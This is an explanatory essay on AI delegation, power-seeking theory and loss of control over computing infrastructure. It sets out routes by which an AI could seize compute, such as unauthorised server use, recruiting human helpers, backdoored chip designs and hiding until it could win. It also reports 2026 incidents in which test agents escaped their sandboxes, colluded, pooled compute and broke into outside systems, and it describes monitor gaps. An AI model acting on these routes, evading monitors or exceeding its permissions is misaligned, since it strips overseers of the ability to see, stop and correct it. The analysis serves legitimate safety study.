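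The artificial intelligence conference AAAI tried AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. These figures reflect respondents' opinions and don't measure how accurate the reviews were.

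People may not have time to review papers, even when their reviews would be useful. AI can write papers faster than people can read them, so Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects that AI will eventually write papers and other AI will review them.

### How much people already delegate

Something similar has begun to happen in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, at a company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output as completed changes per engineer, and it had nearly reached the target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes.

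Review didn't keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from about the same date, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. People were doing more reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the changes.

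The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

AI companies may have gone further. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. It runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work without people. At level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building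 AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These figures are self-reported. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It used its own models to make the ratings and plans to give outside evaluators access to such measurements.

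Human supervision can also involve less checking by people than it seems to. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked all of them and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second automatic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. People may see much more of the agents' work in the ordinary course of their jobs, but machines already do most of the systematic checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

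### Whether AIs would still need people

People might be hard to replace even if they do little of the work. Vinding, who attributes most human ability to society and its tools, points out that nobody has written down most of what people do at work. Oil workers know how to turn the right valves, and everyone knows something about reading faces, but people learn these skills by trial and error and often can't explain them. Sotala quotes Vinding's conclusion that any system would have to work with this know-how to expand the economy.

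Sotala finds the argument less convincing than it once was. Tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI learns well from enough examples, and companies can install sensors to collect more of them. For instance, DeepMind's software improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15%, although engineers had already worked hard on them. Companies can also reorganise so that they no longer need the old know-how. Amazon's warehouses, for example, store goods in an order that makes little sense to people, and a computer tells the workers where to go.

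Results from He and colleagues give Vinding some support. AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022, but only by about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Old software often depends on decisions that nobody recorded, which would explain the difference, though the newer collections also use more modern technology. Sotala would expect the lack of records to become less of an obstacle as companies replace their old code.

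Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia*, a 2008 paper for a workshop at the AGI-08 conference, that an AI would do best by trading. He reasoned that the rest of the economy keeps improving while the AI improves itself, so the AI gains by specialising.

People and an AI can both gain from trade even if the AI is better than people at everything. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or 10 machine parts in an hour, and a person can make one design or one part. The AI gives up 100 designs for each part it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades 50 designs for one of the person's parts, both gain.

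But the gain may be too small to live on. If another copy of the AI costs $2 an hour to run and makes ten parts an hour, each part costs 20 cents. A person who makes one part an hour then can't earn more than 20 cents an hour. People would earn more if chips were scarce, because each hour of the AI's time would cost more. Rapid growth in computing power would therefore reduce what people can earn, even if every trade remained voluntary.

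The difference in speed makes people even less attractive as partners. To a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, an hour of human work would feel like 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Sotala asks whether such a mind would hire a person or another digital mind that finishes in what feels like an hour. If it sent an office a question at five on Friday and got the answer at nine on Monday, the wait would feel like more than seven years.

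This applies only to mental work, as Sotala notes. A factory takes as long to make a part for a fast customer as for a slow one, so AIs might keep buying manufactured goods from people long after they stopped asking them for advice. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* describes how even this trade could end. The AIs would gradually acquire the knowledge and resources to make computers and everything else themselves, and would then trade only with one another.

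Sotala combines Hall's and Vinding's arguments into a single sequence. AIs first trade with people because they need people, but as the AI community grows, they trade more among themselves until they have little use for people. In Hall's scenario, the community grows from 30,000 human equivalents to 5 billion in a decade. It would have to multiply by 3.3 each year, doubling about every seven months. The world's stock of AI chips has grown at about that rate in recent years. At the stock's slower growth rate in the year to mid-2026, the same expansion would take between twelve and thirteen years.

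The scenario therefore needs hardware to grow no faster than it already has, but it also needs AIs that can each replace a person, and enough electricity, factories and customers to sustain that growth for a decade. Anthropic's 30,000 agents happen to match Hall's starting number, but they work under human direction and aren't each equivalent to an employee.

### Watching from outside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what people would see if they stayed at their natural speed while a society of software minds accelerated. At first they could record what the minds did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. If the minds ran a thousand times faster than people could read, one day of their activity would take almost three years to review.

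Eventually people could measure only rough properties such as energy use. Hutter added that the records might look meaningless, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. He expected people could do little more than watch "some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter".

He didn't think connecting brains to computers would solve the problem for long. The brain's capacity is limited, so any rapid growth would have to happen in the artificial part. Someone who kept pace this way would become mostly machine, and their biological part would eventually be superfluous.

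Hutter assumed an extreme acceleration that may never happen. People can also supervise something without following every event. Shareholders, for example, rely on accounts and audits instead of watching each employee. But audits work because the auditor can follow the business and doesn't answer to its managers. If only an AI could read the records, people would depend on its honesty, which is the problem Barak and Edelman's readers raised about AI testers.

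### When people remain part of the comparison

How much people slow an AI down depends on what else is slow. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, of which 70 are thinking, 20 are physical tests and 10 are decisions and checks. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the 70 hours to about four minutes. The project then takes about 30 hours if people keep the decisions and checks, or about 20 if the AI takes those over, so keeping people involved makes it about 50% longer. An organisation could easily accept that delay for the sake of safety.

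Now suppose the project needs 90 hours of thinking and no physical tests. With people making the decisions, it takes a little over 10 hours. An AI working alone finishes in six minutes, about a hundred times faster. A company that insisted on human decisions would struggle to compete with one that didn't, unless customers or the law required human decisions. People are therefore likely to keep up for longest in work such as construction, medicine and manufacturing, and to fall behind first in mathematics and software, including, unfortunately, the software that runs the computers.

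Advantages other than speed matter. Barak expects boards and voters to distrust AI leaders, who would have to be much better than human ones to win the same position. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, so a person can sometimes supervise a much more capable machine. A mathematician may need only a day to confirm a proof that took years to discover. A company director can't confirm a ten-year strategy in the same way, but Barak and Edelman expected people to remain competitive with AI in long-term strategy.

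People equipped with AI can compete with AI acting on its own as long as they understand the work well enough to object to it, and can get it done another way when they do. An engineer who rejects a bad change and asks a different model for a new one is still directing the tools, but one who approves changes without reading them, because hundreds more are waiting, is not. If engineers at two rival firms work the second way, the firms may mostly be competing through their AI systems, with little human judgment on either side. Whether the people at those firms keep any power then depends less on their skill than on whether the AI continues to follow instructions.

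## How an AI could gain control of the computing power people depend on

Vinding's claim that human ability lies mostly in tools also supports a pessimistic argument, because people who owe their ability to tools could lose it along with them. The argument has four steps:

1. People's advantage lies mainly in their tools.
2. The most important tools run on computers.
3. Whoever has operational control of those computers can withhold the tools or turn them against their users.
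4. An AI more capable than people might gain that control.

Losing a tool matters much less if people can soon replace it or manage without it, so the argument assumes that they can't, which is truer in some cases than others. In December 2015, attackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. People recovered in both cases because they could still reach the equipment and knew how to work it.

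The argument also assumes that control of AI chips brings control of other computers. Hospitals and power companies run mostly on ordinary processors, so an AI could take over every H100 in the world without gaining control of a hospital's ventilators. It would gain power over the hospital only if the hospital relied on AI services, or if the AI could use its chips to break into the hospital's computers.

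Operational control is of little use to an AI if using it would harm the AI itself. For example, an AI that shut down the electricity grid would soon shut down its own data centres too. The last step also assumes both that an AI could get control and that it would try to.

### Why an AI might want computing power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the best-known reason to expect an AI to try to take control of computing power. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "drives". For example, a robot built only to play chess could play better with more computing power, so it would have a reason to break into other people's computers.

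Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Computing power seems a good example, because an AI could use more chips to think for longer, run more copies of itself or keep backups, whatever its goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. They published the final version in 2021. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

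POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have.

An agent with more options has more power. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that its designers have switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

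The main theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which Turner and colleagues count by shuffling the rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent cares about its average reward in the long run and can settle in any of ten rooms or in a shutdown state. If eleven different rewards are distributed among these states, shutdown gets the highest one in only one in eleven of the possible arrangements, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the rest. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is optimal for most ways of rewarding the player, because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes and a dead one can't reach any others.

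The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds, and real AI systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends part of the theory to slightly suboptimal policies. The theorem doesn't cover computers or other resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is the best one for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour.

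### Objections to the inference

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to seek it because he values his time more. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire extra computers, because doing so would delay the milk. Gallow assumed that an AI's desires were random and asked which choices would be rational given those desires. He found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's desires and allow more choices later, but no general bias toward acquiring resources.

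Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the third claim, and he concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish it.

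He also objects to counting reward functions. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. In the example with ten rooms, a Dreamland of 100 states would contain the best state in 100 out of 110 cases, so most optimal agents would go there willingly. That would be an easy solution to the danger, unless any sensible agent would see that the 100 states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

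Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but shows that it often makes no prediction. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that only wants to bring one about prefers the second. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

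But Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. It predicts relatively little when there are many rivals and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values. Today's computing power is closer to the second case, since the largest owner holds only about a quarter of it. Tarsney leaves open when one agent's power must come at the expense of another's. Computing power is a rival good, so an AI that took chips for itself would leave less for everyone else.

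These objections seriously weaken the claim that any sufficiently capable AI would try to seize computers by default, but they matter less for an AI with an ambitious task. Developers choose goals deliberately, and they build some agents to pursue long, open-ended projects, such as making a model as good as possible, for which more chips are nearly always useful. Such an agent would seize more chips only if it valued them above staying within its permissions. That depends on its training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

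### How many copies a fleet could run

An AI with enough computing power might not need to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that numbers could be enough. He imagined that a developer trains the first AI with roughly human abilities around 2036, using 10^30 operations, and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power that trained the model could then run it for

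10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years. Spread over a single year, that is about 300 million copies, roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the human brain. Her central estimate for running a copy is ten times Karnofsky's figure and would give 30 million copies. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its rate on 8-bit numbers, and might achieve 30% of its 16-bit rate in practice. At that rate, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would need more than five years to do the 10^30 operations in Karnofsky's training run.

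The same method gives a smaller number for a fleet that exists. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which at 30% use provide

1.7 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 5.1 × 10^20

operations a second. Dividing by 10^14 gives about 5 million copies. If they worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 21 million people with 40-hour weeks.

The result depends almost entirely on how much computing power a copy needs, which nobody knows. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy treated anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second as a plausible amount needed to match the brain.

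| Operations per second for each copy | Copies on 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Cost of running a copy for an hour, at $2 per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 51 million | 7 cents |
| 10^14 | 5.1 million | 67 cents |
| 10^15 | 510,000 | $6.67 |
| 10^17 | 5,100 | $667 |

Existing models suggest a figure at or below the low end of this range. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, with about two operations per parameter, so writing 50 fragments a second takes around 4 trillion (4 × 10^12) operations a second. But DeepSeek-R1 can't replace a human employee, and a model that could might be much larger or have to think for much longer. Chips that generate text also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so 30% use is optimistic.

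Five million copies of one model would be less useful than 5 million different people, because the copies would know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. But they could share work easily, and their controller could run fewer copies at a higher speed if a task required it.

### Does research need more chips or more researchers?

An AI might advance very quickly on a modest number of chips if its copies could improve its software without needing more. But much of AI research consists of training experimental models, so even a million researchers would achieve little without chips to test their ideas on.

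Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with the equation

Y = [a C^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, C is compute for experiments and L is the work of researchers, human or AI, all measured relative to today. The share *a* reflects the importance of compute, and ρ shows how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, then even an unlimited supply of researchers can raise output only to *a*^(1/ρ) times today's level. With *a* at one half and ρ at −0.4, for example, the limit is about 5.7 times. If ρ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

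In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could replace compute quite easily, so compute did not limit progress. When they took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, researchers could hardly replace compute at all, and adding more researchers achieved almost nothing. With data on only four companies, they could not determine which model was right.

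Other work from 2025 suggests that many useful ideas need little compute. Peter Barnett examined 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100s. But the compute used for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that the largest models have grown faster than the laboratories' computing power, so laboratories can run fewer experiments close to that size. If progress depended on such experiments, he argued, it should already have slowed.

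A compute limit would make a sudden takeover by a small, hidden AI less likely. It would also give an ambitious AI a stronger reason to acquire more chips.

### Routes to control

An AI may gain control most easily if people hand over the work of running data centres. In 2016, Google's engineers used recommendations from DeepMind's software to cool their data centres. By 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling itself, although operators could take back control at any time. Companies could delegate job scheduling, security monitoring and repairs in the same way, each time for good commercial reasons. An AI that handled all of these would have most of the operational control without having broken any rule. People could still withdraw its permissions, at least until they no longer knew how to do the work or could not tolerate the interruption.

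An AI might also earn money and rent chips. Many kinds of office work pay far more than 67 cents an hour, so a copy that costs that much to run could pay for itself, but hardly any work would cover a cost of $667 an hour. An AI can't legally sign a lease, so it would need a person or a company to act for it. Large clusters take months of negotiation even for well-known firms, but renting a few hundred chips is much easier. If each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, 333 H100s could run a thousand copies for about $670 an hour.

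An AI could avoid paying rent by using computers without authorisation. Karnofsky worried that AIs could find weaknesses in their own company's servers and appear to do their assigned work while using the machines for something else. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. But even DeepSeek-R1 needs nine H100s, so an AI running a large model would have to hide its use of expensive chips that their owners want to keep busy. Taking 333 of the more than 220,000 processors at Colossus 1, about 0.15%, might go unnoticed, but taking half would stop Anthropic's service.

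Human helpers could supply whatever the AI lacked. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit them with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and use them to rent servers and buy property. Some helpers might not know they were working for an AI. Those who did know could expose it. If each had an independent 5% chance of going to the police, a group of 20 would have a 36% chance of keeping the secret, and a group of 50 would have an 8% chance. People who use AI to seize power for themselves would have less need to keep secrets from their own side.

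The slowest route is to design new machines. Google already uses AI to lay out parts of its TPU chips. An AI that designed whole chips and data centres could include a backdoor for itself that human engineers would struggle to find. Other companies would first have to test and manufacture the designs, which takes years. But because the world's computing power is growing so quickly, the new machines could soon make up most of it.

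### Machines that need people

By any of these routes, the AI would be using chips in buildings that people own, guard and repair, so it couldn't hide a large number of them for long. At about 1,450 watts each, 333 H100s need roughly half a megawatt, which could easily escape notice in a large data centre. But 1.7 million would need about 2.5 gigawatts, and the power companies would know where it was going. They could also cut the supply, and most data centres have only a day or two of fuel for their backup generators.

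Repairs are a less urgent problem for an AI. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of them. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, the fleet would have lost about 9% of its chips a year and half of them in a little over seven years. A cooling or network failure could stop everything much sooner, and for now people have to do most of the physical repairs.

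New chips would be the hardest thing to obtain without human cooperation. Making them depends on TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers, which rely on thousands of suppliers. Robots might eventually do this work, but an AI that turned against people before then would have to rely on existing chips as they aged.

Mutual dependence makes an early, open attack unattractive to an AI, but the AI could wait, providing useful services while people keep supplying it with electricity and chips. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as rebels usually avoid fighting alone. He thinks they would first need at least one safe "headquarters", with servers and factories that people couldn't easily shut down. He thinks such a base could make people reluctant to attack it, as a small country with dangerous weapons can already do with its neighbours.

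If several labs have powerful models that obey them, they can also use those models to detect and resist one that doesn't. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between AIs doesn't help if they all coordinate against people, and he thinks similar training might give them similar goals. Copies of the same model probably have the best chance of cooperating. Models from rival labs would have to find and trust one another without their owners noticing.

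### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think arguments of this kind are too quick to infer an AI's power from its capability. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* defines power as the ability to change one's environment. A model may be able to write excellent trading software, but it has power over a bank's money only if the bank connects it to the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, through limited permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, instead of relying on every system to have good goals.

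They also expect organisations to give AI systems more permissions only slowly where mistakes would have serious consequences. A system that took its instructions far too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in 2025 that people hadn't waited for such proof. Doctors, lawyers and officials started using chatbots at work soon after they appeared, often without permission. Good behavior in small jobs is also poor evidence against the case Karnofsky worries about, in which an AI behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity. And some capabilities are themselves ways to gain power. An AI that is very good at finding weaknesses in software may be able to break into the bank's systems without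 being given access.

The distinction still shows where people can intervene. People gave AI systems almost all the power those systems have today, and most of the routes above need somebody to grant access, sign a lease or fail to check a machine. But the evidence from software companies so far doesn't support the prediction about human work. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as AI took over the writing, and Anthropic leaves most of the systematic checking of its agents to machines. If the same happens as AI takes over running data centres, AI systems could gain operational control over much of the world's computing power without taking it from anyone.

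## What losing control of computing infrastructure would look like

People who let AI run their data centres would have handed over control willingly. Whether that counts as "loss of control" depends on the definition.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts with the support of over 30 countries, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, these could arise if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The definition also says that regaining control can be expensive or impossible, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

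The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives a broader definition. It covers any model that goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results.

Suppose a company's AI agent locks the company out of a rented server, and the cloud provider switches the server off the next morning. The company lost control under the think tank's definition but not under the international one, because someone could still easily stop the agent. The international definition suits the dispute about computing power better, since pessimists fear that people in general will lose their tools, which is far worse than one company losing a server for a night.

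Some researchers grade loss-of-control incidents. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ends at level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is widespread. People who own computers may find it more useful to ask what they can still do with their machines.

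| What the owner can no longer do | A sign that this has happened |
|---|---|
| See what runs | Outsiders notice what the machines are doing before the owner does, or chips use power that no recorded job explains |
| Stop it | Programs or accounts come back after the owner removes them |
| Redirect it | The machines continue with an old task after the owner assigns a new one |
| Afford to stop it | The owner keeps postponing shutdown tests, or restarts a suspect system before finding out what went wrong |

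Owners may lose these abilities in a different order, but seeing what is running usually matters first, because nobody stops a program they don't know about. Stopping and redirecting are also separate abilities, since an owner may be able to cut the power to a building but not change what its machines do. None of the signs proves that an AI is responsible, since human hackers and poor record-keeping can produce most of them too.

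### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security problems escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to the test.

OpenAI mainly lost track of what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access within days. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand how far the problem went. They tightened security and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out again. OpenAI did not uncover what the agents were doing until an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*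 (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

Outsiders noticed the breach first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source five days later.

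OpenAI also lost some of its ability to direct the machines. It had given the agents separate tasks, but they exchanged messages without permission, divided up work and pooled the computing power assigned to each test. Some dropped their own tasks to help the group. Part of OpenAI's computing power therefore went toward goals that nobody at the company had set. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept working because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score it, so the extra work did not improve their results.

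OpenAI never lost the ability to stop the agents. It began ending the tests on 19 July, although agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day it shut down the service that ran the agents' software during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI could also accept the disruption because its products and customer data were unaffected.

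This was not a loss of control by the international definition, since OpenAI regained control within days of discovering the problem. The think tank's definition is harder to apply. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks, but mostly because it wasn't watching them.

Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The company says the monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

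The agents' own restraint was a weak safeguard. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One paused for the same reason, but continued after it mistook another agent's instruction to go ahead for authorisation.

Anthropic also discovered incidents late, when it searched the records of its own security tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test, this time after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

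### How the pauses of 2026 ended

The companies' responses are evidence that people have not yet lost control. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run, which was still on hold on 26 August. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

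Anthropic stopped outside organisations' security tests of its models and briefly halted its own. Dey reported in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the external tests had resumed by the end of August with new safeguards. The company had also suspended some riskier training exercises for several weeks. Most of these had resumed, but some remained on hold until people could review them or Anthropic made further changes.

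Both companies could therefore stop important work and bear the cost, which OpenAI described as significant. But most of the work they stopped was training and testing. Neither withdrew its main products from customers, which would have been a much harder test of effective control. OpenAI also said the summer pause did not halt all its research.

It is less clear how well OpenAI can now see what its agents do. Before restarting in October, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It reported finding no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

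According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), outside reviewers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research also discovered a weakness earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

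### Copies on other people's machines

OpenAI could end the July attack largely because the agents depended on its own computers. Stopping an AI that had copied itself to machines elsewhere would be much harder.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication but that they were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on tests of these skills had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

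These tests measure separate skills in simplified settings, while a real attempt would need all of those skills in sequence. A model that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth may pass the test, but in a real attempt one of the failures might alert somebody. The results also predate the models that escaped their test environments in 2026, so they may understate what current models can do. Even a capable model would need to run on expensive chips without their owners noticing.

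### What it would take to regain control

People can disconnect a data centre if they know a rogue AI is running only there, but if it is running in many places, they have to find it first. *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to know who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

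*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three emergency measures for a worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 1962 one such American test put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, though most stayed on. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also cut off electricity and water for millions of people, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Any chips that survived could continue to run the AI.

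Another option is to shut down the internet everywhere, but no one can turn it off from one place, because thousands of companies and governments run its parts and its designers built it to work around failures. Copies of the AI could also keep running inside data centres disconnected from the internet. A shutdown would cut off services that hospitals, banks and shops rely on, and make it harder for governments to coordinate their response.

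The third measure is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. Some of it could search for the rogue AI's copies, while simpler programs could spread through networks and occupy the computing power that the copies need. Computing power used by one program isn't available to others, so these programs would take it from people too. They might also be hard to control or remove afterwards.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of the measures is reliable and that each brings great uncertainty and catastrophic side effects. But his study was preliminary and covered only drastic steps that could be taken quickly and without international agreement. It doesn't rule out closing data centres one at a time, which might work if people acted before the AI had spread. Early detection is therefore far more useful than a better last-resort measure.

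### The price of switching off

CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 gives some idea of what happens when organizations lose the use of their computers. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that it caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. A later study found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks the researchers could observe, though CrowdStrike disputed the study's methods.

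CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but six days later about 3% of its customers' Windows machines were still offline.

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia. Two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the network address of an important database. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers fixed it by hand, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The website Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems at over 3,500 companies. Parametrix estimated that American companies lost between $500 million and $650 million.

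Both outages were partial, and people expected them to end soon, so many could wait. Most of the world's computers kept working, and nothing was trying to prevent the repairs. A long shutdown could cost more each day as stocks ran out, or less as people found other ways to work. The outages also involved ordinary computing, so they don't show the cost of losing AI services.

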